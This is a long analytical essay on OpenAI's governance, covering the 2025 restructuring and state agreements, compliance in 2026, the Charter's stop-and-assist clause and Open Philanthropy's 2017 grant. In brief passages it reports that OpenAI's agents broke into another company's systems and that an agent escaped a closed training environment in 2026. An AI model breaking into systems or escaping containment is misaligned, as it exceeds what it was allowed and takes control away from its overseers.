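So the dispute helps show how far anyone could rely on nonprofit control, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI chose profit over safety. The directors had a legal duty to humanity and every right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. Reinstating him did not necessarily breach that duty, since a laboratory without staff can do very little for humanity. OpenAI says it came out stronger, with five new independent directors within months, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline. These were improvements, but none would help a future board dismiss a chief executive against the wishes of the staff.

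Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case went on but offered him an earlier trial (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in the spring of 2026, and in May the court dismissed it because Musk had sued too late. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity, so unless a higher court revives the case, neither side can cite the result as a verdict on the mission.

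OpenAI has pointed out that Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and stood to profit if OpenAI faltered. That is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't refute them. It also shows why the law relies mainly on public officials, who have no competing business, to protect charities. The trial was still useful to outsiders because OpenAI's directors had to testify under oath about how the nonprofit supervised the company.

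### What survived the restructuring

If OpenAI had become an ordinary PBC, its charitable purpose would have been much less binding. Under the old structure, the mission and the Charter came before profit, whereas directors of a Delaware PBC have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a second letter in May that only large shareholders can sue to enforce the public benefit, and that no reported case showed any had done so.

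The attorneys general restored part of that priority. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee effectively has a right of approval over the company's actions on these matters, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware News (2025) announced that Delaware's attorney general had secured matching conditions. Both states also had the company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles.

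The following comparison is based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
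| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
| Returns above the caps go to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's shares | About 2 percent, by press reports | Roughly 9 to 19 percent, by press reports | 26 percent, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public needed caution.

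OpenAI has not published the full terms of the caps or the warrant, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps limited everyone's returns to $1 trillion in total, and that 2 percent of that belonged to the nonprofit. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $20 billion under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. At $10 trillion, it would receive about $9 trillion under the old structure and $2.6 trillion plus the warrant under the new one. The restructuring leaves the nonprofit richer if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and probably much poorer if AGI produces the extraordinary wealth that OpenAI designed the caps for.

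The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Now the nonprofit can intervene only through its say over safety and its power to appoint and remove directors. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

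OpenAI's defenders can fairly point out that two attorneys general examined all this and did not go to court. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta described a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half and said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. He had access to documents the public has never seen, so his decision is decent evidence that the final arrangement was legally defensible.

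Bonta agreed only not to object, provided OpenAI's information was complete and the deal was fair to the nonprofit, and he waived none of his rights. His agreement was not a finding that OpenAI had stayed true to its mission. Neither he nor his Delaware counterpart accepted the plan OpenAI first proposed, and they would not have needed 20 concessions if that plan had served the mission.

Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, critics could expect its directors to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Since then, that special duty has covered only safety and security decisions. When OpenAI sets prices or lobbies against a bill, its directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any other public benefit corporation may. A critic who judges those decisions more strictly because OpenAI is a charity is either relying on a duty that no longer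 covers them or arguing that OpenAI should never have given that duty up. The attorneys general could drop their legal objections on the public's behalf, but they could not forgive OpenAI on behalf of employees who had joined because of the old structure.

### The first year under the agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 points in the agreements. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, usually because nobody had seen evidence to the contrary. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and the rest as partial, uncertain or not yet due. The group, which had opposed the restructuring from the start, listed no clear breaches.

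The best evidence for OpenAI came from the Musk trial. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Its requests for more information had delayed other models, and Kolter said the company had not pushed back. A committee that existed only for show would probably not have delayed anything. But Kolter did not explain in detail what had worried the committee or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for a few more days of testing.

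Not For Private Gain raised more doubts about whether the committee could do its whole job. Its members are part-time, and there was no public sign that they had their own staff to help supervise a company with thousands of employees. The agreements do require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the company employs the safety researchers, but the description is still worrying because the nonprofit's main remaining power is to overrule the company on safety.

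The group also questioned whether the company's directors had considered only the mission before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. It did not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. An accident can happen even under directors who care only about safety, so the incident alone doesn't show that they weighed profit against safety. Critics would need records of who decided what, and why, to show that.

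OpenAI also had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, put him on the safety committee and gave him only an observer's seat on the company's board. The agreement refers to a "current" director, which Christiano was not when OpenAI signed it, but a newcomer who has spent years on AI safety probably serves the agreement's purpose better. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards, with duties to the mission in one role and partly to shareholders in the other.

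Some of them also have money at stake. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The contract may have been a good one, and ordinary companies also have rules about such conflicts. But a charity may not exist for anyone's private gain, and that rule gives critics a firmer standard than the vague aim of benefiting humanity. They can ask whether directors with no stake in Cerebras approved the deal and what other offers those directors considered.

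OpenAI's spending on charity has been modest so far. The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, but it began the year with only about $14 million on hand and did not receive its new shares until late October. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain noted that this was less than 1 percent of the value of its stake, while Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, a foundation set up to help people through the arrival of AGI had little time to spend the money usefully.

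The agreements also require the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had published none by September 2026, a month before the first anniversary, and none seems to have appeared by early December. If OpenAI has missed the deadline, it has failed to meet a requirement that most of its rivals don't have, since Delaware law doesn't require PBCs to publish such reports.

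## The Charter's commitment to stop competing and assist

The missing annual report would also have been a good place for OpenAI to explain what it intends to do about the stop-and-assist clause. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in the report that it still stood by the clause and to describe any steps it had taken to prepare for it. By then the clause was more than eight years old, since OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026).

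### What OpenAI committed to

OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do".

The words "we commit" mean less than they seem to, because OpenAI used them to introduce every principle in the Charter, including some loose ones about cooperation. But the stop-and-assist clause is the only place in the Charter where OpenAI named a future event and said what it would do when that event came. OpenAI also wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout the development of AGI, so dropping the clause halfway would be hard to justify. An announcement that a company will give up a race means little if the company may change its mind once it starts losing,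 so it would be a weak defense for OpenAI to say that it called the Charter a "strategy" and that companies revise their strategies.

OpenAI never explained whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. It probably meant its own mission of benefiting everyone, much as Open Philanthropy meant its own outlook when it used the same term for OpenAI's leaders. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude more than a result, so a developer might qualify by taking the danger seriously even if it could not yet control its models. OpenAI set no test for either quality and named no outside judge, so it kept the decision for itself. A "project" could be a government programme or a foreign laboratory as well as an American company.

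OpenAI was more precise about what it meant by "close". It defined AGI and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example. But it said only that this "might be" a typical condition, and it did not say whose estimate of the chance would count. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, so if OpenAI can choose which forecast to use, it can largely decide whether the condition has been met.

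"Before we do" is ambiguous. It could mean that the rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, in which case the commitment would not apply while OpenAI is level or ahead. Or it could mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI has built AGI, in which case a rival level with OpenAI could trigger it. The first reading fits better with the idea of conceding a race to the leader, but the second fits better with OpenAI's stated worry, because a race leaves the least time for precautions when the competitors are level.

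OpenAI left the details of its help to "case-by-case agreements". It might lend the other project its researchers and computers, or hand over its safety research, and it might or might not keep selling the models it already had. The other project could also refuse the help. But under the clause's wording, only the specifics depend on an agreement, so OpenAI would still be committed to stop competing with that project if the talks failed.

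### The principle of staying at the cutting edge

Directly below the clause in the Charter, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. On paper the two commitments are compatible, since OpenAI can try to lead until a suitable rival gets close to AGI and then stop competing. Staying near the front also helps OpenAI carry out the clause, because judging how close a rival is takes experience of building cutting-edge models, and a company that had fallen far behind would have little help to offer.

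The Charter's commitment to stop competing conflicts in practice with its aim of staying at the cutting edge. If OpenAI keeps up with every rival, the clause never applies on the narrower reading of "before we do". A company that has spent years hiring people who want to win, and raising money from investors who expect it to, will also find it hard to conclude that a rival is winning. When OpenAI argued in 2025 that it needed more capital, it described rivals overtaking it as a danger to its mission, even though the clause would give it a reason to help if the rival were value-aligned and safety-conscious.

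### The clause applied to December 2026

Anthropic is the obvious rival to test the clause on, and by OpenAI's own account AGI is close. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's prediction, made by early 2025, that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". That term ends in January 2029, a little over two years after December 2026. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only 15 months after December 2026. Such a system would not be AGI under the Charter's definition, since AI research is a small part of the world's economically valuable work, but a company that expects one so soon can't easily claim that AGI is far off. If OpenAI thinks it has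 a better than even chance of building AGI within two years, it can hardly put an equally strong rival's chance much lower.

Anthropic does seem to be as strong as OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. After its release on 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead was equal to about four months of progress. About a week later, on 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

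Anthropic is close to building AGI but not ahead of OpenAI, so whether the Charter's clause applies depends on what "before we do" means. The clause could already apply if the phrase means before OpenAI builds AGI, which it has not yet done, but not if it means before OpenAI itself comes close.

OpenAI's example of a trigger has a similar problem, because "success" might mean building AGI or building it first. Suppose three evenly matched developers each have a 70 percent chance of building AGI within two years. All three pass the test if success means building AGI, but none passes if it means building it first, because each then has at most a one in three chance. On that second reading, the clause would never apply to a close race among three developers, which is the kind of race OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. On the first reading, if all three had adopted the clause, each would have to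 stop competing and offer to help the other two. This might lead to a joint project, which would be a fairly good outcome for anyone worried about a race, even though the requirement sounds absurd.

Public benchmarks are also a poor guide to who is ahead. Curi and colleagues reported that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Anthropic can keep its best models private too. To apply the clause honestly, OpenAI would need to know about its rival's unreleased models, and the rival would have to trust OpenAI enough to tell it.

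OpenAI could also make the clause irrelevant by deciding that it has already built AGI, since no rival could then build it first. Curi and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's leaders openly invoked the arrival of AGI when they presented Astra. The clause matters only while AGI is near but nobody has it, and OpenAI has a good deal of say over when that period begins and ends.

If Anthropic pulled clearly ahead, OpenAI would have to decide whether it was an acceptable project to assist. OpenAI would have trouble denying that Anthropic is safety-conscious. On 30 November Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But people close to the company disagree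 about it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon but thought the company was "trying its best", while admitting that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. More than a thousand people later signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

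Hubinger's description is enough for Anthropic to qualify as "safety-conscious" if the term means caring about the danger, but nobody qualifies if it means having the danger under control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI probably did not intend the stricter meaning, because no project could have qualified for its help under that test, even in 2018.

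The term "value-aligned" gives OpenAI much more room to refuse. In a message that Not For Private Gain also quotes, Altman wrote before OpenAI existed that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He might feel the same about Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among his fiercest competitors, and he might be right. But OpenAI would be judging a rival's values when a favourable verdict would mean giving up its own business, so an outsider would have good reason to discount an unfavourable one.

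Most readers would probably take the narrower meaning of "before we do", under which OpenAI had no duty to stop in December 2026. Critics who say OpenAI has already broken the clause must rely on the wider meaning and also argue that Anthropic qualifies.

### Whether racing can betray the clause

Some critics would say that OpenAI has betrayed the clause anyway, simply by racing. Their best argument is that OpenAI said it wanted to prevent a late-stage race without time for precautions, yet it has been one of the fastest competitors in such a race.

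A conditional promise can also create duties before the condition arises. A man who promises to drive his neighbour to hospital when her labour starts would be wrong to sell his car in her ninth month, even though he would not yet have broken his promise. Similarly, once OpenAI's leaders believed AGI was near, they should have worked out who would decide whether a rival qualified, what evidence they would want and what help they would offer.

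OpenAI has shown no sign of doing this. Not For Private Gain asked it in November 2025 to disclose any information about how it would put the clause into practice, and was still asking ten months later. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending has made it harder to stop competing. Altman acknowledged in April 2026 that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looked weird, though he thought the purchases would help to spread prosperity. OpenAI needs customers to pay such large bills, and would find it very hard to give them up. But its computers would be one of the most useful things it could offer another project.

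OpenAI's defenders reply that OpenAI also announced in the Charter that it meant to compete, so anyone who expected it to hold back before a rival got close had misread the document. If competing before that point counted as a breach, the condition about a rival getting close would have no purpose. On their reading, OpenAI promised only to concede under certain conditions, which still left it free to race until then.

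OpenAI's defenders can also argue that a lack of public preparation for this commitment proves little. Companies rarely publish plans to stop competing, and a list of rivals OpenAI would be willing to assist would upset investors and staff. An agreement between two leading competitors that one will stop competing could also raise antitrust problems, so OpenAI might have good reasons to discuss it only with lawyers.

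The defenders have the better argument about racing itself. Evidence that OpenAI sped up to keep the clause from applying would change that, but nobody has produced any. The critics have a point about preparation that the defenders don't fully answer. OpenAI could have named the people who would make the decision and published the questions they would ask, without listing any rivals or revealing any talks. Doing so would have had little downside, and the agreement OpenAI made with California in 2025 was an obvious occasion for it.

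OpenAI has a duty to prepare for stopping and assisting another project because it promised to do so, and a developer that never made this promise has no such duty. Failing to prepare would be a much smaller fault than refusing to stop when the time came.

### The clause's legal force

Before the restructuring, the clause had some legal force inside the company, because the for-profit arm's operating agreement, which Lawfare quotes, ranked the Charter's principles above profit. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* treats this as a legal duty on the people who ran the business. Investors would therefore have had little basis to complain if OpenAI had stopped competing under the clause. It is less clear that anyone could have forced OpenAI to stop, because the agreement didn't specifically require it to act on each principle.

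OpenAI's first restructuring plan did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general insisted on including it, and a lawyer in the Delaware office told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions that we got".

The two states described the concession differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI committed to using the Charter's principles to execute the mission. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI undertakes to "publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI could argue that keeping the Charter on its website meets California's condition, though that reading seems too narrow because the sentence also records what the company will do with the principles.

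The agreement does little to protect the Charter's wording. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents. Neither rule mentions the Charter, so OpenAI could edit the clause without triggering either. California's agreement identifies the Charter only by its web address, and the two sides might well disagree about whether that means the October 2025 text or whatever OpenAI has posted there since.

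Not For Private Gain argues that the clause would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. This may be slightly too pessimistic. OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under the California agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone, so the attorney general could go to court if the company openly renounced the Charter. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions could also help. If conceding a race to a safer project counts as such a decision, the directors could not refuse merely because it would ruin the shareholders. But by September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how broadly it interpreted "safety and security".

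Even then, only the attorney general could bring that case. Neither a rival that thought it deserved OpenAI's help nor an employee who joined because of the clause is a party to the agreement. A judge would also be reluctant to rule that some other laboratory was "value-aligned", and would probably accept any honest decision by OpenAI's directors. OpenAI would take a larger legal risk by rejecting the clause than by interpreting it so narrowly that it never applied.

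### The principles of April 2026

OpenAI has stopped talking about the clause, though it has not disowned it. Altman left it out of the five new principles he published in April 2026, and he did not say whether they replaced the Charter or added to it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, but earlier that month OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" in its public policy agenda and linked to Altman's list. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German news site heise, describes a wider change of emphasis, from safety and the long-term risks of AGI in the Charter to prosperity and who holds power in the new principles.

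Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not say whether OpenAI's commitment to stop competing still stood. He could have confirmed in a sentence that it did. If OpenAI had dropped it, that was a major change, and he owed readers an explanation.

Altman could have made a respectable argument for dropping the commitment. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the safer future as one "where power is broadly distributed". If OpenAI joined its strongest rival, the two might control more of the world's most capable AI than any company does now. OpenAI had the same worry in 2018, when it promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it evidently considered a reckless race in the late stages of AI development the greater danger. It may have changed its mind since, but people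 who relied on the clause would still deserve to be told and to have time to object.

In the new principles, the closest thing to the clause is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to solve serious safety problems with others before it goes further. In some ways this covers more than the clause did. It would apply if OpenAI were a year ahead of everyone and found that it could not control its next model, whereas the clause would not, because no rival would be close. It also doesn't require OpenAI to judge anyone's values.

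Altman's statement is a much weaker commitment, though, because "we expect" makes it a forecast. If OpenAI never paused for anyone, it would have broken no promise. And after a pause OpenAI would resume its own work, whereas under the clause it would help somebody else finish theirs.

### The statements on slowing down

Within five months OpenAI's leaders were saying that the time to slow down had nearly come. Pachocki's warning came in early September 2026, and on the 12th Amodei published a long essay arguing that developers should pace the frontier, or deliberately slow the development of the most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman agreed within hours, and so did Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

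Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. Altman therefore did not mean that OpenAI would stop. Berkowitz doubted that the four companies agreed on what "slow" meant or would follow through.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". But Constantin (2026),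 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to any that didn't.

Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, by contrast, OpenAI would accept falling behind if the right project was ahead. Altman and Brockman also praised commercial competition because it "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. This praise was part of only one of the three ways of looking at AI they described, and elsewhere in the post they worry about going too fast, but the Charter expressed more concern about competition.

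Still, shared limits suit the race of 2026 better than the clause does. With four large American developers competing, OpenAI could join Anthropic and leave Google and Musk's company racing against them both. Limits that applied to everyone would slow the whole field, and no developer would have to vouch for a rival's values first. But shared limits need everyone's agreement, while OpenAI could carry out the clause alone. Amodei also conceded that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

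The November proposal could even make the clause easier to apply, because it suggested that developers measure their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores a week earlier. If rivals published scores for their unreleased models, it would be much easier to tell who was ahead, although predicting text is very different from doing most of the world's valuable work.

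OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for the others. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it paused parts of its frontier development, and it restarted its largest training run on the 28th. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, and said it had done so "at a real competitive cost". These pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to give up some speed for safety than any of the statements are. But by mid-November it was level with Anthropic, so it had kept its place at the front despite the pauses, whereas the clause would require it to give that place up.

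## Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat as an endorsement

Open Philanthropy's grant of March 2017 gave the safety community another reason to trust OpenAI, a year before OpenAI published the Charter. OpenAI made no promise to the public by accepting the grant, so if the grant is also a reason to hold OpenAI to a higher standard, the reason can't be that OpenAI broke a promise.

### The terms of the grant

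OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed a broader arrangement. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year in general support, not tied to one project. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and good basic research.

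Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than the money because it wanted to be close to one of the few groups at the front of AI research. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than groups that only worked on the risks. It also expected safety research, its own cause, to look more respectable and offer better careers if a leading laboratory took it seriously.

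Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" even though the two organisations had disagreed at first. OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it said new ones would not surprise it.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories mattered most, although it also consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories. Someone who lives with two of an organisation's staff knows more about it than a stranger would, but is less likely to notice or report its faults. The disclosure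 was proper, and it gave careful readers a reason to discount the endorsement.

### The end of the board seat

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years. By then, it would be enough if Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become a positive force for reducing risk, even if OpenAI was not one yet. This was a lenient test, since OpenAI could pass while still doing harm.

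The three years ended in 2020, and Open Philanthropy let the arrangement lapse. It does not seem to have published the deeper review. Karnofsky stayed on the board until the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he resigned because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI issued no press release about his departure, so Loeber had to estimate the date from old copies of its website.

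OpenAI did announce that Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was joining its board that September. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had chosen her to take his seat. A reader replied that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended her but not forced the board to accept her. In 2024, after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, Toner publicly accused him of repeated dishonesty, as Hetzner (2024) reported, but she was giving her own view, not Open Philanthropy's.

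The people behind the grant have said little about what it achieved. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally share, and thought it hard to show what difference a single director makes. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. Both men may be right, but Open Philanthropy had explained publicly and at length why it trusted OpenAI, and outsiders never got a comparable account of whether OpenAI had justified that trust.

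### How people inherit trust

Everybody relies on inherited trust, since nobody has time to investigate every employer or charity. In 2018, for example, a young researcher might have trusted Open Philanthropy because it explained its grants carefully. Seeing that it had funded OpenAI and taken a seat on its board, she might have concluded that OpenAI was serious about safety and taken a job there. Her friends, knowing she was careful, would then have thought better of OpenAI too. A few years later, a congressional aide might have noticed how many people who worried about AI worked at OpenAI and felt reassured.

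The aide has probably never heard about the shared house or the planned review. He may also count one judgement several times. Suppose he first gives OpenAI an even chance of being trustworthy, and thinks people are twice as likely to endorse a trustworthy laboratory as an untrustworthy one. One endorsement should raise his estimate to 67 percent, and three independent ones should raise it to 89 percent. But if the researcher and her friends were only relying on Open Philanthropy, he has heard one independent endorsement and should stay at 67 percent.

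Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, foresaw something like this within weeks of the grant. The $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that donors had committed to OpenAI, so some people had called the seat cheap. Hoffman argued instead that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's visible support for it as a safety project.

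Several commenters disagreed. One asked why OpenAI would need anyone to make it look legitimate when it had famous founders and could hire whomever it wanted, and suggested that it might simply have valued Open Philanthropy's input. Another could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he worried less about people who already followed the subject than about those who would arrive a year later and take the grant for an endorsement. He thought that if the other safety groups Open Philanthropy funded didn't speak out about OpenAI's problems, newcomers would take their silence for a consensus.

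Another good objection was that OpenAI did not yet have the $1 billion in the bank. Open Philanthropy's $30 million turned out to be almost a quarter of all the donations the nonprofit ever received. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that year's costs. The grant was therefore a useful amount of money, which undermines Hoffman's argument because it relied on the sum being small, though OpenAI could also have gained credibility.

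Later critics charged instead that Open Philanthropy had helped build a dangerous company. In 2022 Karnofsky replied that the grant was "a small fraction of the funding OpenAI has received" and had never been crucial. The first claim was true by then, because Microsoft had invested far more. Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have set up its for-profit arm and raised money from investors a little sooner, or its other donors would have given more. He remembered Altman's approach as a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not".

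These replies are fairly convincing about the money, but they don't address Hoffman's point. If Altman was keen to have Open Philanthropy involved and didn't need its money, he presumably valued something else about it. That could have been Karnofsky's advice as easily as his reputation. Moskovitz also pointed out that young companies routinely give board seats to major early backers, so the board seat may need little explanation.

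It is hard to say how many people the endorsement influenced, and nobody seems to have measured it. In a forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), one commenter defended the grant but said the main downside they could imagine was that it had "served as an implicit endorsement" and so led members of the community to work at OpenAI. The commenter doubted that most of them had gone there because of the grant. OpenAI could also offer them large computers, good colleagues and a chance to work at the front of the field. The grant probably drew some people in and made others feel better about a choice they would have made anyway.

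### Whether an endorsement binds the organisation endorsed

Even if Open Philanthropy's endorsement led many people to trust OpenAI, the claim that OpenAI should therefore have to meet a higher standard still needs an explanation, because an endorsement is the endorser's act. When a critic praises a restaurant, the cook doesn't owe the next customers a better dinner than the cook next door does.

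One answer is that OpenAI invited the endorsement, publicized it and benefited from it. OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, and OpenAI staff reviewed the funder's explanation of the grant before it went online. In 2018 OpenAI named Karnofsky as a director in the same post that welcomed Jaan Tallinn, a well-known backer of AI safety work, as a donor. When Toner joined, OpenAI (2021) said her appointment advanced its "dedication to the safe and responsible deployment of technology".

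Even so, the resulting duty is limited. A man who gets a flat because a friend vouched for him to the landlord does not have to be a better tenant than his neighbours, who signed the same lease. But if he loses his job and knows the landlord is still relying on what the friend said about his income, he should tell the landlord. Pressuring the friend into keeping quiet would be much worse than saying nothing himself.

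OpenAI likewise owed some candour to the people who trusted it because Open Philanthropy had endorsed it. A rival that nobody vouched for would not have this additional duty in the same form. But the duty gives critics no reason to blame OpenAI more than that rival for testing a model badly.

The people who vouched for OpenAI, including Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and anyone who encouraged a friend to join, had a duty to keep checking on it, and would have had that duty even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly. Similarly, a teacher who recommends a babysitter and later hears that she leaves children alone ought to find out whether it is true and warn the parents. This duty justifies more scrutiny of OpenAI, but only from those who vouched for it. A journalist or regulator who never recommended OpenAI would need another reason to look at it more closely than at Google DeepMind.

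Karnofsky's position shows how hard this duty can be to carry out. He wrote that he was careful about what he said of OpenAI, partly because loose public talk about important organisations causes trouble for everyone, and partly because he owed it confidentiality and could not freely share what he had learned as a director or as the husband of a former employee. A responsible director behaves this way, but it means that a funder who joins a board to watch a company more closely may be less free to tell anyone what it sees. Open Philanthropy could have reduced the problem by agreeing with OpenAI at the start that it would publish the result of its three-year review, even if only as a yes or no.

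Some people blame the funder. In 2024 a LessWrong user argued that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any further say in AI safety decisions. The user wrote that anyone could have predicted OpenAI would put progress ahead of safety, because private companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. Others replied that the grant was meant to influence OpenAI's governance, not to speed up the company. One pointed out that the board seat might have looked like a success if Altman's dismissal in 2023 had lasted. Another concern was that funders will stop making bold bets if they are punished for every one that fails.

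If the critics of the grant are right, they have a case for judging Open Philanthropy more harshly, but not OpenAI. The funder's mistake also wouldn't excuse anything OpenAI did.

Karnofsky did think OpenAI should meet an unusually high standard in one respect. He wrote that even the models it had released so far created risks, by adding to the hype around AI and speeding up its development. He admitted that this was "an unusual standard to hold a company to", but thought it appropriate because the technology is dangerous. That reason would apply equally to a laboratory with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

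### The exit agreements

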